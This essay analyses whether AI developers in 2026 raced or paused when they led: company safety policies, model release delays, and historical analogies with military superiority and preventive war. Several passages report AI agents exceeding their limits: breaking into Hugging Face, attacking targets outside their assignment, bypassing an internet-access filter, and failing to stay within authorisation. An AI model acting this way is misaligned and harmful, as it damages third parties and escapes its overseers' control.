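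OpenAI attached four conditions to any adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's.

The clause depends on what a rival does, regardless of who is ahead, so OpenAI could use it even while leading if a weaker competitor released a dangerous model. Similarly, the clearest result of the laboratory game was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so.

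A reasonable argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm once criminals can get help with an attack from a rival's model. But the argument works only if the two models are about equally dangerous. If OpenAI's is more capable, looser safeguards could enable attacks that the rival's model can't help with. OpenAI's third condition covers this case, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

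Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and cited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on extreme AI risks. The Decoder noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The timing was awkward for OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the company has ever used the clause.

In a later document about its legal obligations, OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework was therefore still in use, but the wording of the clause may have changed.

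### Anthropic's rule about a significant lead

Anthropic's rule depends on who is ahead. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. The July 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to delays in two situations.

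If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will do so only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a similarly strong argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

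The rule includes no such promise when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts the most corner-cutting. The commitment is therefore weakest in the situation where developers are probably under the most pressure.

Anthropic also doesn't define a significant lead, so it is unclear how much delay the first commitment would require. Suppose it counted anything above three months as significant, and its lead shrank by a month for every month it waited. A five-month lead would then commit it to a delay of up to two months, and a two-month lead to none. Leads are usually short and Anthropic can't see rivals' unreleased models, so it will rarely have clear evidence that it is far enough ahead. It also has a reason to doubt its own lead, since the obligation ends when it stops believing that it has a significant one.

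The threshold for a highly capable model is high too. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress becomes twice as fast as its earlier record pace, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. This second test may be close to being met, because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, though compared with the previous year rather than the record pace.

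Anthropic justifies the rule by the danger of falling behind. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

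Like Anthropic's warning about close contests, this reasoning comes from a company that benefits from the conclusion. Its claim about safety research is also open to question. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi takes Amodei to concede that a company can set an example of responsible practice from second place. Such a company would have less money and weaker models to study, but it could still do a lot of useful research.

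Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old promise was less firm than many people thought. Its first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to cases where any other developer was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

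The old rule, however, held Anthropic to strict safeguards unless it had a reason to lower them. The new rule sets weaker commitments for future models, and Anthropic must do more only once it has evidence about its rivals. The change therefore favours continuing over waiting when nobody knows who is ahead.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments by rewriting the policy, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules, and that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also argue that if the real problem is that no company can stop alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

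Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the change more favourably. The old rule gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could trigger a very expensive pause. The new policy keeps the existing safeguards and requires regular reports on overall risk, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They would rather the company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would probably not keep, though they note that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself.

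In April 2026, Anthropic responded to one reading of the new policy by clarifying that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate. It did so in November, when it delayed training its next model and, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei described the training delay as a proactive step and said no safety incident had prompted it.

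## What leading developers did with their leads in 2026

Developers began holding back language models well before 2026. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a short prompt for several plausible paragraphs. Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the research team that built it, according to Tech Trenches. OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, citing the risk that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained and published a model of the same size. OpenAI sold no products at the time, so the nine-month wait cost it no revenue, whereas the companies that held models back in 2026 were selling billions of dollars' worth of AI a month.

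### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic first had models as capable as Mythos in February 2026, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). On 7 April it gave Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in usage credits to partners working on cyber defence, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It kept the model from everyone else because attackers could have used it too, but an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches. On 9 June, with stronger safeguards ready, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

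Mythos Preview was most clearly ahead at writing exploits, the code an attacker uses to take advantage of a software flaw after finding it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one score and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

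A month earlier, Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* had reached nearly the opposite result, putting Mythos Preview about three weeks ahead of the trend in cybersecurity and GPT-5.5 about six weeks ahead. According to Epoch AI, most of the difference arose because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, and because both models were close to the maximum score on several older benchmarks. Harder tests published later separated the two models. The UK government's early comparison, in which GPT-5.5 looked only slightly worse, therefore probably understated Anthropic's lead. But GPT-5.5 cost a quarter to a fifth as much per token (the unit of text that developers charge for), so the gap would be narrower for an attacker with a fixed budget.

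Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend, but Anthropic's estimated lead over OpenAI was shorter. If the trend had continued, a typical leading model would have matched Mythos Preview in early November. OpenAI would have done so in early August if it had stayed three months ahead of the trend. That gives Anthropic a lead of about four months from the day its partners got access, though the uncertainty intervals allow anything from no lead to about a year.

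The lead in general ability was shorter. Point Estimate calculated that Mythos Preview would score between 160 and 161.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, one or two months ahead of the trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues for a much larger jump, using Anthropic's own version of the index. Point Estimate points out that Anthropic's chart shows only its own models, so readers can't tell from it whether the company was catching up with its rivals or pulling away from them.

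On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores about as high as that estimate for Mythos. Counting from February, Anthropic was probably ahead of every model on sale for eight to 12 weeks. It then waited another 47 days while a rival's comparable model was on sale. When Fable 5 came out, ProPakistani reported that it led Epoch AI's index by one point, but another edition of the scores puts it 0.3 points behind.

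These figures mostly support Amodei's statement in October that the delay had probably used up much of a lead of several months. The best estimate of the lead in exploit writing is also several months. In general ability, the lead was two or three months at most and was gone by June. Anthropic would have lost some of its lead anyway, because any new model needs some weeks of testing before release. Amodei was also defending his company, in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed nine ways in which Anthropic's conduct fell short of its stated aims. Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had cost the company money. They included support for a Californian safety law and a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled firms, and Mythos was the only delayed release among them.

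Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter when it held Mythos back, so any cost of doing so is hard to see in its accounts. The company could also keep selling its Opus models. In the security firm Irregular's test of complete cyberattacks, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 16.6% of the time and Mythos Preview 29.2%, so the public had access to much of the ability Anthropic was withholding.

Defenders used their head start heavily. At 21 large organisations, disclosures of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. In June they reached about 1,500, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing (simulated attacks on its own systems)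 in under three weeks.

Some of this would have happened without Mythos. Project Glasswing paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier AI tools had. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

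The head start lasted about half a year. In October, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, nearly matched Mythos at writing exploits. The same month, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity.

Anthropic may have had other reasons to wait. Its model cost several times as much per token as its competitor, which made it harder to offer to everyone, and computing power was scarce. The announcement also brought the company enormous publicity. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Amodei's nine decisions were costly but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The coming share sale better explains why the wait ended than why it began, because Anthropic filed its confidential paperwork at the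 beginning of June and released Fable 5 about a week later.

### GPT-6 Astra and the answer to it

OpenAI's pause in August followed a security failure. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, hundreds of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the most dangerous level in its Preparedness Framework, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet tighter controls. *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company's largest planned such run stayed on hold until 28 August.

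OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users. It set the public version to refuse advanced cybersecurity requests and reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Outside testing gives some support to the stated reason. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra before release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

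It is unclear whether OpenAI was ahead when it paused, because outsiders could not compare Astra with rivals' unreleased models. Once on sale, Astra had a slim lead. It scored 167 on Epoch AI's index, while Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, scored 166, a gap equivalent to less than a month of progress.

The pause can't have delayed OpenAI's launch by much more than the four weeks between the company's August announcement and the launch, and customers used Astra despite the limits on cyber functions. Astra received about 13% of businesses' AI spending in September, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable, according to data from the expense-management company Ramp reported by Mint. On OpenRouter, customers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years.

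Anthropic had also paused some work that summer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies slowed down after security failures, regardless of which was ahead.

Amodei published his first essay on pacing, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He called for the industry to slow the improvement of AI models, and proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination between developers on speed, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk also backed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't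 needed, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security. According to Tech Trenches, the technology analyst Ben Thompson called the proposal unrealistic and aimed mostly at political control of AI.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. Mint, citing a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources, reported that the company was weighing a new release to keep pace with OpenAI, while also assessing the model's safety and the cost of bringing it to market. Anthropic declined to comment. The report is the year's most direct evidence of a developer considering a release because a rival had overtaken it.

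This is still limited evidence. Developing a model takes months, so Astra could have affected when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, but not whether Anthropic built it. The timing suggests some hurry, since Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Fable 5.1, while the next flagship, Fable 5.2, came out seven weeks after Opus 5.5. But Anthropic was about to sell shares, and some potential investors were reconsidering its position as the leading supplier to businesses. That might have made a company hurry even if it had never been in first place. Other investors told Reuters that they saw no immediate major threat, because large businesses are slow to change suppliers.

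The release didn't strictly contradict the essay, because Amodei had asked developers to slow down together and Anthropic hadn't promised to slow down alone. But the most prominent advocate of pacing had released a stronger model before any common limit existed. By October, Mantell and Stewart listed Opus 5.5 and Astra as tied for first place.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved it (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

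The decision came during a wider pause at OpenAI. On 20 September, an agent in one of the company's training runs bypassed a filter on internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

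No public test shows whether GPT-6.1 was ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's released models weren't clearly ahead, because Opus 5.5 had just matched Astra on Epoch AI's index and overtaken it on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. OpenAI still withheld the whole GPT-6.1 model from every customer, a stricter measure than the limits on Astra in September. This suggests that being behind doesn't always push developers to release.

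OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October. Its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after that planned release. In the meantime, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index in October, the closest Google had come to first place since February, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to shelve GPT-6.1 that did not depend on whether it was leading. Companies give these models access to files, accounts and software, and an agent that exceeds its instructions can damage a customer's systems as well as endanger the public. OpenAI was also under political scrutiny, because Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach earlier in September. Another public failure could have cost the company more than losing a few weeks of sales.

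### Anthropic's training delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's files from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

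The essay also disclosed that Anthropic is holding back the general release of some newer models until it has better misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to wait, because crude filters turn away honest customers. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1 did, according to TecAdmin.

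Anthropic made the decision before its November releases. Its prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a delay of more than a month, according to Tech Trenches. At the time, Opus 5.5 was tied for first with Astra, and Gemini 4 Argon was close behind, so Anthropic had no clear lead among released models.

Anthropic gained a small lead on 9 November, when Fable 5.2 went on sale and reached the top of the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, thought Fable 5.2 was the best choice for the hardest tasks but not obviously better than Opus 5.5 for everyday work. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day at $3 and $15. By late November, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models had the same score on the scoreboard in Parekh (2026),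 in *AI*.

A delay in pretraining doesn't affect what a company can sell that month. Fable 5.2 was already on sale, and customers will notice the delay only when the next generation arrives late. Shareholders showed no alarm, and Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, according to the Associated Press, though the index funds' purchases may explain part of the rise.

#### Can anyone check it?

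Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, because outsiders never saw the original start date, won't see the new one, and can't judge when the security work is finished. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining another model and been about to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, it would have given up nothing by announcing a pause. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick.

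The prospectus is the best evidence that Anthropic moved a date, because false statements to investors carry legal risk. Tech Trenches accepts the change for that reason. The prospectus doesn't establish how long the delay was or how Anthropic used its computers in the meantime. An evaluator with access to the company's computing records could settle both questions.

Critics also compare Amodei's essay with a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional staff and that leaked in October. Under the draft, the government could ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The essay proposes broader government powers to block training or deployment when a model's safeguards are inadequate for its abilities. It also calls for mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded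 evaluators and a waiting period before new models can help build their successors. Anthropic may have changed its mind after the criticism, or it may want less from Congress than the essay suggests.

#### Is six weeks long enough?

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks the delay is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects his model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is low because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. Staff can keep testing ideas with help from AI models and use the results when the run starts.

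Lifland expects a larger effect from Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses new models for capabilities research. He predicts that if the company kept to the wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These delays are much longer than the three days from a single wait in the earlier illustration because the rule would apply to one model after another. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All of his estimates are medians from very wide ranges.

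Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far too short for the United States to slow down that much alone. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If that failed, he would have American developers continue as slowly as they could without losing to China.

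#### The company's case

Amodei's strategy depends on Anthropic being at or near the frontier. In what he calls a race to the top, one company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies became much more interested in a practice once a few recruits had mentioned it. A company with weak models would attract fewer staff and customers, and so would put less pressure on its competitors.

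Amodei rejects stopping altogether because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first and because he expects great benefits from it. But he doesn't use China as an argument against every delay. According to thezvi's summary of the essay, he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He treats that lead as a reason for patience, but says the gaps between American companies are so small that a six-week delay puts a company at a disadvantage.

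Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley used numbers to argue against Anthropic stopping alone. Suppose there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic gets to very powerful AI first, and a 60% chance if another company does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first by continuing, which is an invented figure, the overall chance of a good outcome is about 67%, compared with 60% if it stops.

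That seven-point advantage disappears if Anthropic's participation makes every company hurry enough to lower the odds by seven points. Mowshowitz makes this objection without the numbers, arguing that when Anthropic races towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to set an example, it leads others to race too. Nobody has measured either effect. The calculation also depends on Anthropic being safer than its rivals. Its staff have every reason to believe this, but outsiders can do little to check it.

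Supporters can also argue that Anthropic gave up more than six weeks. Dearnaley reads the essay as showing that Anthropic has moved a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. If so, the reassignment could slow its progress more than postponing a training run, though outsiders can't easily verify it either.

#### Replies in December

OpenAI published a statement on the same day as Amodei's essay. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to commit to the same. Tech Trenches objects that the statement sets no threshold or timetable and names nobody to enforce it.

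In early December, thezvi reported that OpenAI had agreed to some form of embedded evaluators and had published figures on how well its successive base models (models that have finished pretraining but not the later stages) predict text. OpenAI suggested that developers could use this measure to track progress and agree on a pace. Such figures would show outsiders how much better each new generation is, but OpenAI would still decide when to test a model and publish the result.

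### Where a lead went with waiting

Mythos Preview is the only case where outside evidence shows a developer waiting while it was ahead. The lead can explain only part of the wait, because Anthropic's advantage in general ability was gone once GPT-5.5 was on sale, and it still held Mythos back for almost seven weeks. Anthropic may have felt less pressure because it was still ahead in exploit writing, or it may have resisted the pressure until the safeguards were ready.

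Anthropic's release of Opus 5.5 after Astra is the clearest case of a developer releasing a model after losing its lead. The loss was mostly commercial, since the gap on Epoch AI's index was only one point. This fits the earlier suggestion that companies fear losing customers to a rival more than they value a month alone in the lead, though the upcoming share sale could also explain the haste.

The evidence doesn't establish either pattern for OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, its shelving of GPT-6.1 or Anthropic's training delay. OpenAI made both of its decisions just after security failures. Anthropic was roughly level with OpenAI when it decided on its delay, unless it had a much stronger unreleased model. These decisions show that a developer can hold back without a clear lead, at least for a few weeks. They also make it harder to argue that Anthropic was patient with Mythos because it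 was ahead, since it later chose to delay training without a lead.

The public record probably makes restraint look more common than it is. Companies have good reason to announce that they are delaying a model for safety, as Anthropic did both times, but they usually say nothing when they consider a delay and decide against it. The discussions that preceded Opus 5.5 are public only because three people spoke to Reuters.

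## Did military superiority press its holders to use it?

The release decisions of 2026 are a small sample because companies made them within a few months of each other. Governments have held military advantages for much longer, and historians can now read much of what officials wrote in private about using them.

### Albright's question to Powell

In early 1993, Bill Clinton's new administration was deciding whether to use force in Bosnia, where Serb forces were killing Muslims and driving them from their homes. Clinton's predecessor, George H. W. Bush, had refused to use American military power there for any purpose, according to Daalder's *The Problem from Hell*. Madeleine Albright, then ambassador to the United Nations, wanted to impose a peace settlement by threatening to bomb the Bosnian Serbs. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president's senior military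 adviser, opposed using force.

Time's *Madeleine's War* reports that Albright asked Powell at a meeting on Bosnia what the point was of having a superb military "if we can't use it". Powell wrote in his memoir, *My American Journey* (1995), that he thought he would have an aneurysm. In a passage quoted by Responsible Statecraft (2021), he said he had told every meeting on Bosnia that the United States could not commit forces until it had a clear political objective. He also recalled telling Albright that the country had used its forces more than two dozen times in the previous three years, each time with a clear goal.

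Powell's position became known as the Powell Doctrine. It extended a set of tests that Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, had proposed in 1984, when Powell was his military assistant. Before using force, a government should be able to answer yes to all of these questions:

- Is a vital national security interest at stake?
- Is there a clear and attainable objective?
- Has the government analysed the risks and costs frankly?
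- Has it tried every non-violent means?
- Does it have a plausible way out?
- Has it thought through the consequences?
- Do the American people support the action?
- Is there broad international support?

None of the questions is about whether the United States is stronger than its opponent. Military superiority can make an objective possible and easier to achieve, but it can't give a country an objective to pursue.

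Albright wanted to stop the killing in Bosnia, and her question was an objection to what she saw as excessive caution. It sounds like Ozbekhan's mistake of inferring "ought" from "can" only if it is taken alone. She later explained that Americans seemed to believe they would never be able to use their military effectively again. The Cato Institute's *Resurrect the Powell Doctrine*, an opinion piece, calls that explanation nonsensical, since the United States had driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait only two years before she asked the question.

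Clinton agreed in principle to air strikes in early May 1993. A month later, his secretary of state said that Bosnia did not involve vital American interests, and in July the administration decided to do nothing, according to *Time*. Sustained bombing came only in September 1995, after Bosnian Serb forces had massacred more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The U.S. State Department's *July 1995 Massacre in Srebrenica* says that the massacre turned Clinton towards force, and that Albright had warned him the war would absorb his re-election campaign. Meisler writes in *Madeleine's War* that three weeks of bombing helped bring the Bosnian Serbs to a peace agreement, and that Albright felt vindicated.

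Clinton held back in 1993 and attacked in 1995. American air power made the bombing possible, but it was overwhelming both times, so it can't explain the change.

### When a state expects to decline

The United States had no close military rival in 1993, so Albright had no reason to fear that the chance to use its forces would soon pass. Scholars of preventive war study states that do have that fear. A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be relatively weaker later. This differs from a pre-emptive attack, which a state launches because it believes an enemy is about to strike.

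Jack Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), argued that the motive for preventive war grows stronger when leaders expect a steep decline, think a later war is likely and believe they can win now. Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999) distinguishes a window of opportunity, in which a state can still attack successfully, from a window of vulnerability, in which others will be able to attack it. Japan faced both in 1941, because an oil embargo was draining its reserves while the United States built a much larger navy.

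In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argued that the state that starts a major war is usually a dominant military power that fears deep and unavoidable decline. His main example is Germany in 1914, which had Europe's strongest army but expected Russia, with its larger population and fast-growing industry, to overtake it within a few years.

A simple calculation with invented numbers separates the effect of strength from the effect of decline. Count lasting peace as 1. Winning a war is worth as much as peace and losing is worth 0, but fighting costs 0.2 whoever wins. A state with a 90% chance of winning can therefore expect 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 if it attacks now. If it waits, and the chance of a later war is q, it can expect

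(1 − q) + q × (later chance of winning − 0.2).

Attacking now is better only in these circumstances:

| Chance of winning now | Chance of winning later | Chance of a later war needed to justify attacking now |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | None is high enough |
| 90% | 50% | Above 43% |
| 60% | 50% | Above 86% |

A strong state that isn't declining has no reason to attack, even if it thinks a later war is likely, because it can fight that war just as well when it comes. A declining state has a reason to attack only if it also thinks a later war is fairly likely and its present advantage is large.

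Two changes to the numbers matter for the nuclear case. If a later war would be more destructive, with a loss of 0.5, the threshold falls from 43% to 30%. If guilt, lost allies and public anger add 0.3 to the loss from attacking first, the threshold rises from 43% to 86%.

The calculation assumes that the state wants only safety. If victory were worth 1.4, because the winner could take territory or install a friendly government, a state with a 90% chance of winning would expect 1.06 from attacking, which is better than peace. It would attack even if it did not expect its power to decline.

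Declining states can also rearm, find allies or make concessions. Britain made concessions as the United States overtook it around 1900. A list of wars that declining states started leaves out peaceful cases like this one, so it makes preventive war look more common than it is.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, less than a month after it first tested one. Japan had no bomb and no prospect of one, so fear of losing the monopoly to Japan played no part. The two countries had been at war since 1941, and American bombers had already burned much of Tokyo with incendiaries.

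The Soviet Union was about to join the war against Japan, which created another deadline. Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that American leaders used the bomb partly to strengthen their position against the Soviet Union, though many historians give more weight to ending the war quickly. As the only country with the bomb, the United States did not have to fear atomic retaliation, but the war already gave it a reason to use the weapon.

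After Japan surrendered, the American nuclear monopoly lasted four more years, until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Under window theory, the United States had a strong motive for war in this period because its advantage was going to shrink, many officials thought the Soviet Union was dangerous, and a later war could be far worse. Quester sets out this case in *Nuclear Monopoly*, where the argument is that an early war with crude atomic bombs would prevent a later one in which both sides had hydrogen bombs.

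#### Who wanted a preventive war

People with different political views supported preventive war or the threat of it. *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of Quester's book, lists the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Winston Churchill, the scientists John von Neumann and Leo Szilard, and the generals Leslie Groves and Curtis LeMay. Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, to prevent a nuclear world war, and would have carried out the threat if necessary. Quester found few people who argued for preventive war in public.

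*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) found more support for preventive war in the armed forces than official policy suggested. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College from 1947, had written that an enemy commits an act of war merely by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction. On that definition, attacking such a force is self-defence. In a secret memo to a Navy board in April 1948, Admiral Ralph Ofstie advocated a preventive war using many atomic bombs.

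In its final report, in December 1947, a board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini urged the country to reconsider what counts as aggression and to be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs marked these paragraphs for President Truman. They didn't argue against the change but told him it was a political decision for him to make, and he never adopted it.

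Some of what Gentile calls preventive war is closer to pre-emption. The Bikini board was worried about a surprise atomic attack, and a country can prepare to strike first in an emergency without wanting a war. American war plans of the period also relied on a fast atomic air offensive because planners wanted to win any war that broke out, which doesn't imply that they intended to start one.

The most public calls for preventive war came after the US nuclear monopoly had ended. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The government disowned the speech. Soon afterwards, Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force's chief of staff removed him from his post.

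Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) found the same pattern in government records from 1949 to 1954. Officials worried constantly about the shifting nuclear balance, and ideas about preventive war were much more common than historians had realised. In September 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that an endless arms race might force the country to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. His administration formally rejected preventive war in 1954.

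The timing fits window theory better than the idea that strength itself tempts leaders to use it. The American advantage was greatest before 1949, but calls for war were loudest as it began to shrink. Before the Soviet test, officials also didn't feel the full pressure of a closing window because they thought they had more time. In July 1949, American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the first test came the next month.

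#### The Berlin blockade

In June 1948, the Soviet Union cut off land routes to the American, British and French sectors of Berlin, which gave Truman an occasion to use or threaten to use the atomic bomb. He supplied the city by air instead. In July, he sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had bombed Hiroshima, to Europe. The historian Holloway notes that the Air Force had not modified these planes to carry atomic bombs and that Truman made no explicit nuclear threat.

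The bombers may still have been meant to remind Soviet leaders of the American nuclear monopoly, which would have been a way to use the advantage without going to war. The airlift succeeded and the blockade ended in May 1949, so nobody can tell what Truman would have done if the city had begun to starve.

#### Why it didn't happen

One explanation is that the United States had too few atomic bombs. In *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), David Alan Rosenberg counted two at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. A team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble each bomb, and only about 30 bombers could carry them.

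In May 1949, a military committee's Harmon Report concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will, and might even strengthen it. Less than a year earlier, the United States had fewer than 70 atomic bombs. Its monopoly was therefore closer to the example with a 60% chance of winning than to the one with a 90% chance.

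A shortage of nuclear weapons can't fully explain why the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union. By 1953 it had more than 1,000, far more than the Soviet Union, and it still didn't attack. But by then the Soviet Union could retaliate with some bombs of its own, so the comparison is imperfect.

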